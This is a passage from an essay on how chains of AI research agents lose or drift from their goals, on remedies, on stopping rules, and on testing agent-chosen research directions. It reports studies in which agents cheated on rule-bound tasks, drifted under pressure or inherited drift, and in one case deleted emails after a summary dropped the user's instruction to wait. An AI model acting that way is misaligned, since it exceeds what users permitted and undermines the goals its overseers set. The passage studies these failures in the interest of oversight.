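A chain can also become aimless, losing its goal without acquiring another. For example, one link reviews papers on lie detection, the next tidies the code for a detector, and a third translates test questions into Spanish. All three do competent work, but nothing connects it to a goal. Someone could work out a drifting chain's new goal by reading its last 20 tasks, but would find no goal in an aimless chain's tasks. Restoring the old goal repairs a drifting chain, whereas an aimless one needs some way of choosing between tasks.

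Unlike a person who spends a year on a project, a predictor doesn't remember why the project began. It starts each request with only what the operators show it, so the text passed from one link to the next must include the goal as well as the current task. A research programme is what *Agents in the Large* (2026) calls a long-lived setting, where finishing a task leaves open much that matters for later ones. The paper distinguishes this from a long task, which ends when the agent meets one objective.

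### How the goal gets lost

Language models can read only a limited amount of text at once. When an agent (a model that acts over many steps) nears the limit, its software usually has it summarise its work, deletes the rest and has it continue from the summary. Engineers call this compaction, and a handoff between two links of a chain works much the same way.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied what such summaries leave out. In one test, agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt asked for lasting constraints. Agents write each summary from the one before, so later summaries don't recover an omitted rule. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted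 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first summary, so the lost rules can't explain why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suggest that a model keeps the information it needs to continue a task but drops some of what it needs to do the task correctly. The reason for a research task is probably just as easy to lose, since a link can improve a detector without the information that the laboratory wanted it for natural secrets.

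*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example of the harm. A user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told. The summary dropped that condition and described the task as deleting spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails.

Summaries can also add commitments. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 prompts for writing summaries and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, an agent can't tell its own earlier plan from an established fact. If one link mentions in passing that medical questions could be tried next, later links can therefore treat that as part of the assignment.

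A link may also replace its goal with something easy to measure. For example, "find out whether the detector works" becomes "run the detector on the test set", because a link can finish that task and report a number. The next link receives the number and tries to improve it.

A chain can also keep pursuing a subgoal after it has served its purpose. Suppose the chain builds 50 test models to compare two detectors. After the comparison is over, later links may keep building test models because the record shows the chain doing so. A link that recognized this as pointless would not be prompted to say so, since its request is only for the design of the next model. The problem will go unreported unless some request is for a judgment of whether the whole project still makes sense.

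### A simple model of handoff loss

Suppose each handoff preserves 98% of the chain's fidelity to its goal. After n handoffs, the chain retains 0.98ⁿ of its original fidelity, which is about 82% after ten handoffs and 36% after 50. If the operators restore the original statement of the goal every ten handoffs, fidelity stays above 81%.

Restoring the goal more often isn't necessarily better. Suppose a restoration takes as much work as one link, and fidelity is the share of a link's work that is useful. Restoring the goal every ten links then makes 81% of all the work useful, compared with 78% for every five or every 20, and 62% for a chain that runs for 50 links without restoration.

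The model treats each loss as independent of the others, but errors can reinforce one another. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) passed texts along chains of models and found that biases too small to notice in one output can grow along the chain and pull the text towards a particular end state. A research chain might be pulled towards yet another benchmark in this way. Suppose that each handoff loses more when the chain has already lost more:

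Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ × (0.98 − 0.1(1 − Fₙ)),

where Fₙ is the fidelity after n handoffs and F₀ = 1. After 50 handoffs, the chain retains about 1% instead of 36%. Restoring the goal every ten handoffs still keeps it at about 73% or more, but only if this also removes the accumulated errors. Repeating the goal wouldn't correct a bad assumption in the chain's notes, much as nobody corrected the wrong line of code in Ought's relay.

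The actual loss may also slow down as the chain gets longer. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect model would end with the original. GPT 5.4 preserved 94% of the content after two edits. At that rate of loss, it would have preserved 23% after 50 edits. In a longer test, it preserved 66% after 50 edits and 59% after 100. The study measured document content rather than fidelity to a goal, but it suggests that assuming the early rate of loss will continue can be too pessimistic.

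About 80% of the damage came from rare, large failures, which an average can hide. If each handoff has a 4% chance of losing half the remaining fidelity and otherwise loses nothing, chains retain an average of 36% of their fidelity after 50 handoffs. But 13% of chains lose nothing, and 60% end with a quarter or less. Even if the operators restore the goal every ten handoffs, a third of the stretches between restorations contain a large failure. The operators therefore have to watch for sudden losses as well as restore the goal on schedule.

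The wording of the handoff also matters. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts out of English and back, up to 100 times. A news story about a lorry driver's fine became one about a small car that received compensation after an explosion. In the version with the most languages, only about 5% of the facts remained after ten rounds. Stricter instructions helped, and at a temperature close to zero, one model's accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) also found that messages degraded faster without an instruction to pass them on accurately. These models were much weaker than today's. The operators can keep the goal itself from degrading by having ordinary software copy it.

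### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents' standing instructions gave them one goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news stories pushed them towards another, such as profit. The drift score is the drop, under this pressure, in the share of the budget that agents invest in line with their goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. In another test, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions.

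*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tests with newer models and had them take over from an older model that had already drifted from its goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), the agents wrote software under a rule that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security, while comments in the code contained arguments for the other value.

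| Test | Models | Length | Measured drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure against the goal (Arike and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 30 steps | 0.51 to 0.93 with a profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 with an emissions goal. A more emphatic goal statement removed nearly all of it |
| Return from a temporary goal (Arike and colleagues) | The same four | Up to 64 steps, then 10 more | Substantial for all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini drifted after only 16 steps |
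| Pressure against the goal (Menon and colleagues) | GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 | 30 steps | Almost none |
| Takeover from a drifting agent (Menon and colleagues) | The same five | 30 steps by GPT-4o mini, then 10 more | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal |
| Code comments against a rule (Saebo and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | 12 tasks | GPT-5 mini broke an efficiency rule in every run by the ninth task. The other two rarely broke it |

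Newer models resist direct pressure well, but many still copy what an earlier agent did. This is worrying for a chain, where each agent takes over from another. The effect depends on the setting, though. When the agents had to rank patients in a simulated emergency room, nearly all of the newer models recovered from the drift they inherited.

Arike and colleagues tested whether drift came from the length of the record or from its content. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the agent drifted much less. When they replaced only the agent's own actions with nonsense, it drifted more as the nonsense accumulated. They treat this as suggestive evidence that agents imitate the pattern of earlier actions. If so, a chain that has already produced 40 pages of detector work will tend to produce more of it, whatever the heading on its next request.

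Agents were also worse at ending old commitments than at making new ones. In some of the tests by Menon and colleagues, the agents bought the right stocks with each new budget but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held. The equivalent for the laboratory would be a chain that starts the right projects but leaves the wrong ones running.

Saebo and colleagues found that models mostly drifted towards values they already seemed to hold. GPT-5 mini readily gave up efficiency for security but rarely did the reverse. The researchers tested only values related to safety, but for the same reason, models might drift faster from a research agenda that goes against a field's habits than from a conventional one.

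In these experiments, one of two goals was clearly right at every step. Research goals are vaguer, and there is less evidence on agents with open-ended goals. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observed persistent agents with memory, tools and email accounts, and found that they did little self-directed work without explicit instructions. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) let an agent set its own tasks, but noted that even a prompt as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment" still limits such an agent. Menon and colleagues also cite Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business in which capable models sometimes failed catastrophically in runs of more than 20 million tokens (fragments of text). None of these sources reports how often agents become aimless, so there is no rate to compare with the drift scores.

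### Ways to keep the chain on its goal

The easiest remedy is to put a fixed statement of purpose in every request. *RECAP* (2026) does something similar for agents, keeping the original instructions after every summary. Because people wrote the statement, repeating it doesn't feed the predictor its own output, and so doesn't add to the danger of sequential chains. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in conversations levelled off on its own and that reminders of the goal made it level off lower. But a clear statement didn't always work when the record showed agents pursuing something else.

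A fixed statement also keeps a mistaken agenda in place. If it reads "improve detectors trained on planted secrets", the chain will continue even after results show that planted secrets are nothing like natural ones. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates a mission from the goals that serve it, which can change while the mission stays the same. The laboratory's statement should therefore define the mission as finding out when models conceal things, and include work on planted secrets only as a goal that the chain can drop.

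The operators can also show the predictor the last ten tasks without the statement and ask what the researchers were trying to achieve. If the answer in several runs is "a higher benchmark score", the chain has probably drifted. If the answer is different in every run, the chain may be aimless. In the investment simulation, the agents that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal when asked, which gives this check some support. But some of the newer agents identified the right goal and still failed to follow it, so it is better to ask the predictor about the work than to ask a link in the chain what its goal is.

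This should only serve as a warning of drift, because a predictor can find a respectable purpose for almost any series of tasks. It might, for example, explain a benchmark of clinical advice as a way to distinguish concealment from ignorance. If the operators adopted that explanation as the new statement of purpose, they would be accepting the drift instead of correcting it.

Re-selection from the top goes further. Every ten links or so, the chain returns to its mission, lists candidate projects again and chooses among them using only confirmed results. This removes the record of past behaviour, which seems to be a large part of the problem. Existing projects should be compared with the new candidates, since agents are poor at dropping them. The disadvantage is that slow projects may be dropped before they can succeed. Re-selection can also entrench a bad agenda, because the same predictor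 with the same criteria will probably keep choosing the same project, and the repetition will look like confirmation. The operators should vary the candidates and criteria, and occasionally ask what would make the mission itself a mistake.

People are best placed to answer that, because they know why the laboratory wanted the work. Their review has weaknesses too. They often read summaries, which may omit the instructions they need to check. If they compare each project only with the one before, they can approve a long series of reasonable steps that ends in a useless project, so they should compare each project with the original mission. If they wrote the agenda, they may defend it, so someone else should review it from time to time.

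The remedies work best together. The mission belongs in every request because including it takes almost no effort, and re-selection deals with inherited habits that stating the mission doesn't remove. Between re-selections, reconstructing the purpose can warn the operators of drift. People then need to review only changes to the mission and the largest changes of project, instead of approving every link.

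### Telling drift from a justified change

Suppose the chain moves from detecting concealment to studying how models express medical uncertainty. This is justified if experiments show that the detector misclassifies uncertainty as concealment, because the laboratory then needs to separate the two. Once it can, that reason no longer supports more work on medical uncertainty, so building a benchmark of clinical advice would need a separate reason.

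The operators can test a change of direction by giving new runs the original mission and the confirmed results, but not the chain's plans or its reasons for the change. If those runs also choose medical uncertainty, the evidence probably supports it. If only runs that have seen the chain's history choose it, the change is more likely to come from the chain's habits. The test isn't conclusive, since new runs may miss something the chain learned from the work, and they may all prefer a consensus direction. Disagreement is a reason for a person to review the change, but the original direction shouldn't win automatically.

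A chain can also keep pursuing its old goal after the goal has changed. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their standing instructions to favour lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3 and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. If the laboratory changes its agenda, it should start a new record instead of editing the statement above the old one.

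Handoffs must therefore record changes of direction as carefully as the original goal. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that goal revisions and unexpected outcomes matter because they should change how an agent continues. For each change, the laboratory could record the old direction, the new one, the result that prompted the change and what would reverse it. If the record shows that the chain turned to medical questions because they caused most of the false alarms, a later link can check whether they still do.

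## Judging results and deciding whether to continue

A sound decision to change direction depends on reading the result correctly. Suppose a detector trained on planted secrets catches 80% of natural secrets in its first test. Before building on this, the chain has to assess whether the result is correct, surprising and important to the agenda, and then whether the direction should continue, change or end. People often answer these questions in referee reports and funding decisions, so the operators can turn each one into a human-level request, though some are much harder to answer well than others.

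### Correctness, surprise and importance

Correctness is the easiest to check. Another team can rerun the test with new secrets, read the code and look for test data that leaked into training. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), an account of an event at that research institute, describes a researcher who had an AI system test algorithms from his own published papers. The system flagged an error in one of them. He investigated, concluded that the system was right and asked the journal to retract the paper.

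The more surprising a result is, the more it needs such a check. Suppose the predictor gave the detector a 2% chance of working on natural secrets. Suppose the test comes out positive 80% of the time if the detector works and, through bugs or luck, 5% of the time if it doesn't. After one positive test, the chance that the detector works is only 25%. A second, independent positive test would raise it to 84%.

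Surprise is also a poor guide to what is worth pursuing. Ai2 found that its AutoDiscovery system could give medical researchers hypotheses that looked statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context.

Importance is harder to check than correctness because it depends on facts outside the experiment. The 80% result may be important because the laboratory can now trust its earlier scores, or unimportant because all the natural secrets in the test were harmless ones that nobody needs to catch. Repeating the experiment would not distinguish these cases, because it would give 80% in both.

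The operators can at least compare the result with what the laboratory wrote beforehand about how each answer would change its plans. If no plan changes, the result probably matters less than expected. This check will miss results that become useful only years later, and nothing available at the time would reliably identify those.

### When to stop

Failures are easier to weigh if the laboratory estimates how often a good direction would fail. Suppose a direction starts with a 20% chance of being good. Each experiment fails 70% of the time if the direction is good and 95% of the time if it isn't. After n independent failures, the chance that it is good is

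0.2 × 0.7ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.95ⁿ).

This gives 16% after one failure, 9% after three and about 5% after five.

A direction with a 5% chance of being good may still be worth continuing. Suppose finishing the project would take six more months, and a good direction would save the laboratory 200 months of later work. The expected saving is ten months, which is more than the six months of work, so the project is worth finishing. If a good direction would save only 60 months, the expected saving is three months and the laboratory should stop. The decision also depends on the alternatives, but not on the time already spent. A new direction that takes the same six months and has a 20% chance of saving 60 months has an expected saving of 12 months, so it is a better choice than continuing in either case.

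Sometimes the best choice is one more experiment. If a good direction would save 100 months, finishing the project isn't worthwhile when the direction has a 5% chance of being good. But a further experiment has a 6% chance of success, and success would raise that chance to 25%. Running the experiment and continuing only if it succeeds saves about 1.2 months on average, so the experiment is barely worth running if it takes one month.

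The payoff in these calculations is a guess, so anyone who wants to continue a project can raise it after each disappointing result. The laboratory should therefore write down the payoff and the probability at which it would stop before the results arrive.

The failures also have to be independent. If all five experiments used the same faulty set of secrets, their results are closer to one failure than to five, which leaves the chance at 16%.

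Continuing until something works is a bad rule, especially for a chain that can easily run many experiments. If each experiment in a bad direction has a 5% chance of success, there is about an even chance of at least one success in 14 experiments. If the only success comes after 13 failures, the chance that the direction is good is about 3%. But if a handoff summary includes the success and omits the failures, the next link would put that chance at 60%.

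Predictors may be biased towards continuing, because people rarely publish accounts of projects they sensibly abandoned. Asking for the laboratory's next paper on detectors also implies that the laboratory kept working on them. The operators would do better to ask what a funding panel would decide, given the full record and several competing proposals, since panels do end projects.

### Open-ended questions

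*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents make these decisions. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computing time to answer each question and write a paper. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

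One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can be used to measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and request a clearer rewrite. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

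The reviewers said the agents' first ideas resembled their own early approaches. The agents went wrong later, when deciding what to do once they had results.

The agents gave up on ideas too easily. The agent working on the tabular detector considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, knew from experience that the signals it had tried don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The individual results were probably correct, but they didn't support that conclusion. A failed small experiment is weak evidence against an idea because small experiments often fail even when the idea is good. If each experiment fails 90% of the time for a good direction, instead of 70%, five failures lower the chance in the stopping example only from 20% to 16%.

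The agents also misjudged which criticisms mattered. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human reviewers later raised, such as hand-picked data, but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated both as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither abandoned its approach and started again. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, so it isn't clear whether it could have recognised a good one.

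The personality paper shows how hard it is to judge importance. Its reviewer, David Africa, picked out the surprising result that a model could learn the style of misaligned answers without becoming misaligned more broadly. The paper's headline result, a comparison with an existing method, was less interesting. But Africa also suspected that the agent failed to produce misaligned behaviour largely because the training sets were small and poorly justified, so the most interesting result also most needed a better experiment.

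The agents stopped too soon. Both used less than half of their model budget, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

These are only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that the question remained open, which may have pushed them towards negative conclusions. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected how they read the logs. But when they repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared. That agent did find a real dataset, but it used up its whole budget in just over two days.

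### Questions with a target and a score

The same model did much better when people supplied the target. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, compliance with harmful requests and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. They tried each method on a small model for about half an hour and received a score.

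On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest ones.

For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after a test and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods have noisy scores, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard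 deviations above their true value.

| Decision | Agents with a target and a score | Agents with an open question |
|---|---|---|
| What to work on | People named a failure and defined it | People asked a question, and the agent chose how to approach it |
| What counts as evidence | People chose and checked the benchmarks | The agent chose the data and experiments |
| Whether a result is an improvement | A higher score | The agent's reading of several reviews |
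| When to drop an approach | When another scored higher | The agent's judgement |
| When to stop | When scores levelled off, or after 48 hours | The agent's judgement, within the deadline and budget |

The agents with a score did change course. For two of the failures, they switched from training on good answers to training on pairs of better and worse answers once the second method did better. This suggests the agents in the open-ended study could have backtracked too, but didn't recognise when they should. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks and software also differed.

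The people who set the task took on most of the difficult judgement themselves by supplying the target. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. They also found that improvements from optimising a single benchmark didn't carry over elsewhere, so the choice of measures mattered a great deal. The briefing also gave the agents a one-line hint on how to improve each score.

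The best methods made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the automatic check on general abilities because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Someone still has to judge whether a less deceptive model is worth that loss, because the deception score doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions.

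A laboratory with a good benchmark for natural secrets could hand much of the work to such agents. Without one, the agents would have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues make the same point about failures that nobody has learned to measure. They also list deciding when to end an experiment early among the skills that automated researchers still need to improve.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

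For directions without a score, the laboratory could use a criterion from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he judged whole research programmes instead of single theories. A programme has a hard core of central claims, which its members protect, and a belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they may change when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict facts that its rivals don't, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if it makes no new predictions, or they keep failing.

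In the laboratory's case, the hard core might be that concealment leaves a recognisable trace in a model's internal activity. When the detector raises false alarms about medicine, the team suggests that it is mistaking uncertainty for concealment. The programme is progressing if this explanation also predicts false alarms about tax law, which nobody had tested, and they appear. If the team instead has to invent separate explanations for medicine, law and poetry, each after seeing the false alarms, the programme is degenerating. The agents' papers in the open-ended study look degenerating by this standard, because the revisions mostly reduced what they claimed.

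Lakatos also described a degenerating problem-shift, in which researchers end up solving only problems they created while working on the original one. A chain that keeps improving its tools for generating planted secrets fits this description. Solving many small problems can make such a programme look busy and successful, so the operators should ask which of those problems existed before the project began.

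The criterion works only if the prediction came before the result. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper on each method, including why it should work, and locked the text before training began. A chain could lock its predictions the same way.

The main objection is that people can reliably identify a degenerating programme only in hindsight. In 1974, Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's help, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later, James Flynn documented large rises in IQ scores between generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more successful of the two.

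Lakatos accepted that degenerating programmes can recover, but Paul Feyerabend argued that this created a dilemma. If funders end every degenerating programme, they will end some that would have recovered, but if they may continue any of them, Lakatos's criterion doesn't help them decide. Lakatos replied that his job was to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists, who could continue with a degenerating one as long as they admitted its failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

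A laboratory has to assign its teams, so it must choose between directions as well as appraise them. It can treat degeneration as evidence that a direction is less likely to be good, then weigh that likelihood against the payoff and the alternatives. It can also make stopping less final, because a chain can restart an old project from its records more easily than a dispersed human team could, provided that the records include the failures. When the laboratory ends work on internal activity, it could write down which result would justify resuming, such as another group finding the same trace in a different kind of model, and have the chain check for that result every few months.

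## Testing a chain against human-directed research

A laboratory could give its chain good rules for proposing, ranking and ending projects and still not know whether the chain chooses better directions than the staff would. A fair test keeps the execution the same and changes only who chooses the direction. Otherwise, differences between the chain's papers and the staff's could come from how well somebody wrote the code and ran the experiments.

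### Four ways to choose a direction

This design is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents. The laboratory takes an agenda, such as detecting concealment, and uses one execution system to pursue four directions, with the same budget for each.

| Who or what chooses | What a comparison with the chain would show |
|---|---|
| The chain | |
| Experienced researchers | Whether the chain could replace them |
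| A random draw from plausible candidates | Whether the chain's judgement adds anything |
| The field's most common choice | Whether the chain does better than following the consensus |

The researchers should also beat the random draw. If they don't, the chain's result means little, because either the candidates are about equally good or the test is too crude to detect good judgement.

The researchers and the chain both add directions to the list for the random draw, and people remove only those that are clearly impossible. To find the most common choice, the laboratory can ask several dozen people in the field what they would do next and group the answers by idea. Someone then rewrites all four directions in the same format so that neither the execution system nor the reviewers can tell where each came from.

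*TasteVal* is a partial precedent, because the same agent wrote the code for both models and experts, and Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell it whether it was working for a model or an expert. Using a separate agent doesn't seem to have held models back, since Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well that way as when it also wrote the code itself. But *TasteVal* didn't test the choice of problems.

Chen and colleagues came closer with their automated alignment researchers. In every run, the agents first read the same literature. They then started from an idea by one of 28 safety researchers in some runs and chose their own in others. However, people had already decided which failure to fix, and an agent could drop the human idea after a fair try. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) provides a precedent for the random draw by comparing a model's choice of 3 experiments out of 16 with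 3 chosen at random.

Using the same execution system for both sides can still favour one of them, because current agents are good at improving a score and poor at interpreting unclear results. If the researchers choose a long study of how models come to keep secrets, they may lose to a chain that chooses another detector, even though a human team would have learned more from the study. The result therefore applies only to that execution system, and human teams should carry out a few of the directions as a check.

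Blinded reviewers then decide which of two finished projects did more for the agenda. The laboratory should ask them again a year later, when they know which results held up. It should also hold back a set of natural secrets that nobody in the test has seen.

### A historical version

Developers could avoid waiting for results by testing the chain on past research. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 2016, describe a field as it stood then and have the model choose a direction. They would compare its choice with what leading researchers chose at the time, with a randomly drawn open problem and with the most common topic. Such a model also fits the safety argument, since Hubinger and colleagues favour predictors trained only on text from before a fixed date.

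Such a test is difficult because results exist only for directions that people pursued, and a popular direction looks better partly because hundreds of people worked on it. Modern agents could run some of the neglected experiments now, but they might make a bad direction succeed by using ideas from later research. A few misdated documents in the training data could also reveal the answers. If the model did badly, it might be because it had less text to learn from.

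The test shouldn't score the model on its similarity to the researchers, because a model that chose a better direction than they did would lose points. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* uses this kind of scoring on 152 papers, giving higher scores to AI systems whose ideas, experiments and write-ups are closer to the human ones. That is a reasonable way to measure imitation.

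### Signs of stalling, wandering and consensus

Each failure has a sign that the laboratory can measure, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Failure | Sign | Rival explanation | How to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Reviewed progress per unit of budget falls | The easy discoveries have run out | See whether researchers can restart progress with the same execution system |
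| Wandering | Blinded reviewers cannot infer the agenda from recent work | The agenda was vague, or results justified a detour | Repeat the exercise with human-directed work, then show the reviewers the results behind each change |
| Consensus directions | Choices match the most common choice in content and value | The consensus is right | See whether the common choice beats the random draw and does as well as the researchers' choice |

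*Does AI speed up research?* gives a good reason to expect progress to slow. It compares an agent to a robot that picks apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches. As of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't produce two weeks' worth. In the four-way test, the same agent carries out every direction. If the researchers keep progress going by moving it to a different problem while the chain keeps sending it back to the first, the chain's choices are at fault.

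The laboratory could test for wandering by showing ten reviewers the chain's last ten tasks and five possible agendas, one of them real. If the reviewers were guessing independently, five or more would pick the real agenda only about 3% of the time. As with a predictor's guesses about the chain's purpose, agreement on a wrong answer suggests that the chain has drifted, while scattered wrong answers suggest that it is aimless.

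When checking for consensus, the laboratory has to compare the value of the results as well as the choices themselves. If a chain makes the common choice and gets equally good results, it may be right, but a survey would have been cheaper. Unusual choices are an advantage only if they lead to better results.

Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official submissions and found none whose main component was new to the literature. The human experts' official submissions had none either, so the result doesn't show that the models were less imaginative than the experts.

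### How many comparisons the test needs

Suppose reviewers prefer the chain's project to the researchers' project with probability p, where 50% would mean no difference. The usual standard is a 5% risk of declaring a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting one that does. The number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

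| True preference rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

The same formula applies to judges that choose between proposals. The 92 pairs in *TASTE* give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a judge with a true accuracy of 60% would have only about an even chance of showing that it was better than guessing.

Each comparison needs four projects, so 194 comparisons require 776 projects. Comparing the chain with three alternatives calls for a stricter threshold, which raises the total to about 1,040. Jaffe and Sherburn's best model cost $282 per run, so 776 small projects would cost about $219,000 at that price. Their experts cost $9,123 per run because they stayed with the project throughout. In the four-way test, people would only choose the direction, but the projects would have to be much larger than *TasteVal*'s 40 hours on a single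 chip.

The laboratory can reduce the number of comparisons by having reviewers score the projects, because scores also measure how much better one project was than the other. If the differences between scores follow a bell curve, about 125 comparisons can detect the same 60% preference.

The comparisons must also be independent. If the laboratory takes ten comparisons from each agenda and their results have a correlation of 0.2, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many, or about 540. In *TasteVal*, for example, Jaffe and Sherburn ran each model six times on every task, but results differed so much between the eight tasks that the tasks accounted for most of the uncertainty. Adding agendas would therefore help more than repeating runs on the same agenda.

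None of this is enough to test for stalling or wandering, which appear only over a long programme. Having both the chain and the researchers pursue 12 agendas for a year would be expensive, and the chain would still have to win on at least 10 of them to meet the 5% standard. A chain that was better 60% of the time would do that in about 8% of such experiments. Long tests can therefore reveal how a chain fails, but they are unlikely to show that it chooses slightly better than people.

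These tests are also slow relative to how quickly models improve. On *TasteVal*, leading models' efficiency relative to the best expert has doubled about every three months since December 2025. *TasteVal* measures experiment design, and agenda setting may improve more slowly. Even so, after a year of testing, the laboratory may no longer use the chain it tested.

### What to do after a failed test

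If the chain does worse than the researchers, people can choose the agenda while the chain proposes candidates and carries out the work. If the chain still beat the random draw, it can probably also compile the shortlist and choose problems within the agenda. If it didn't, people should choose the problems too, or divide the budget among several plausible ones.

A laboratory shouldn't treat a result that falls short of the 5% standard as proof that the chain is neither better nor worse. It should decide in advance how much quality it would give up for much faster decisions. A chain that chooses slightly worse problems could still be worth using for week-long projects, but the same loss would matter much more in a two-year research agenda.

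### How laboratories divide the work

The leading laboratories already work roughly this way, though not because of a test like this one. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people still choose the priorities and which ideas to pursue, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That share is weak evidence by itself, because deciding to end a project takes far fewer words than writing its code. But people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

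OpenAI published a second report in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), which still describes people as central. Agents working without help succeeded on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. The estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In the November report, researchers also described where the main ideas behind recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), they credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change.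 Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste, but one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining its research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people remain in control and mostly use AI as a research assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, but "led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, so a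 person still chose the task.

These reports describe who chooses the directions but don't show that people choose them better. The comparison with a random draw would test whether the researchers' confidence in their own taste is justified.

### Limited reading time

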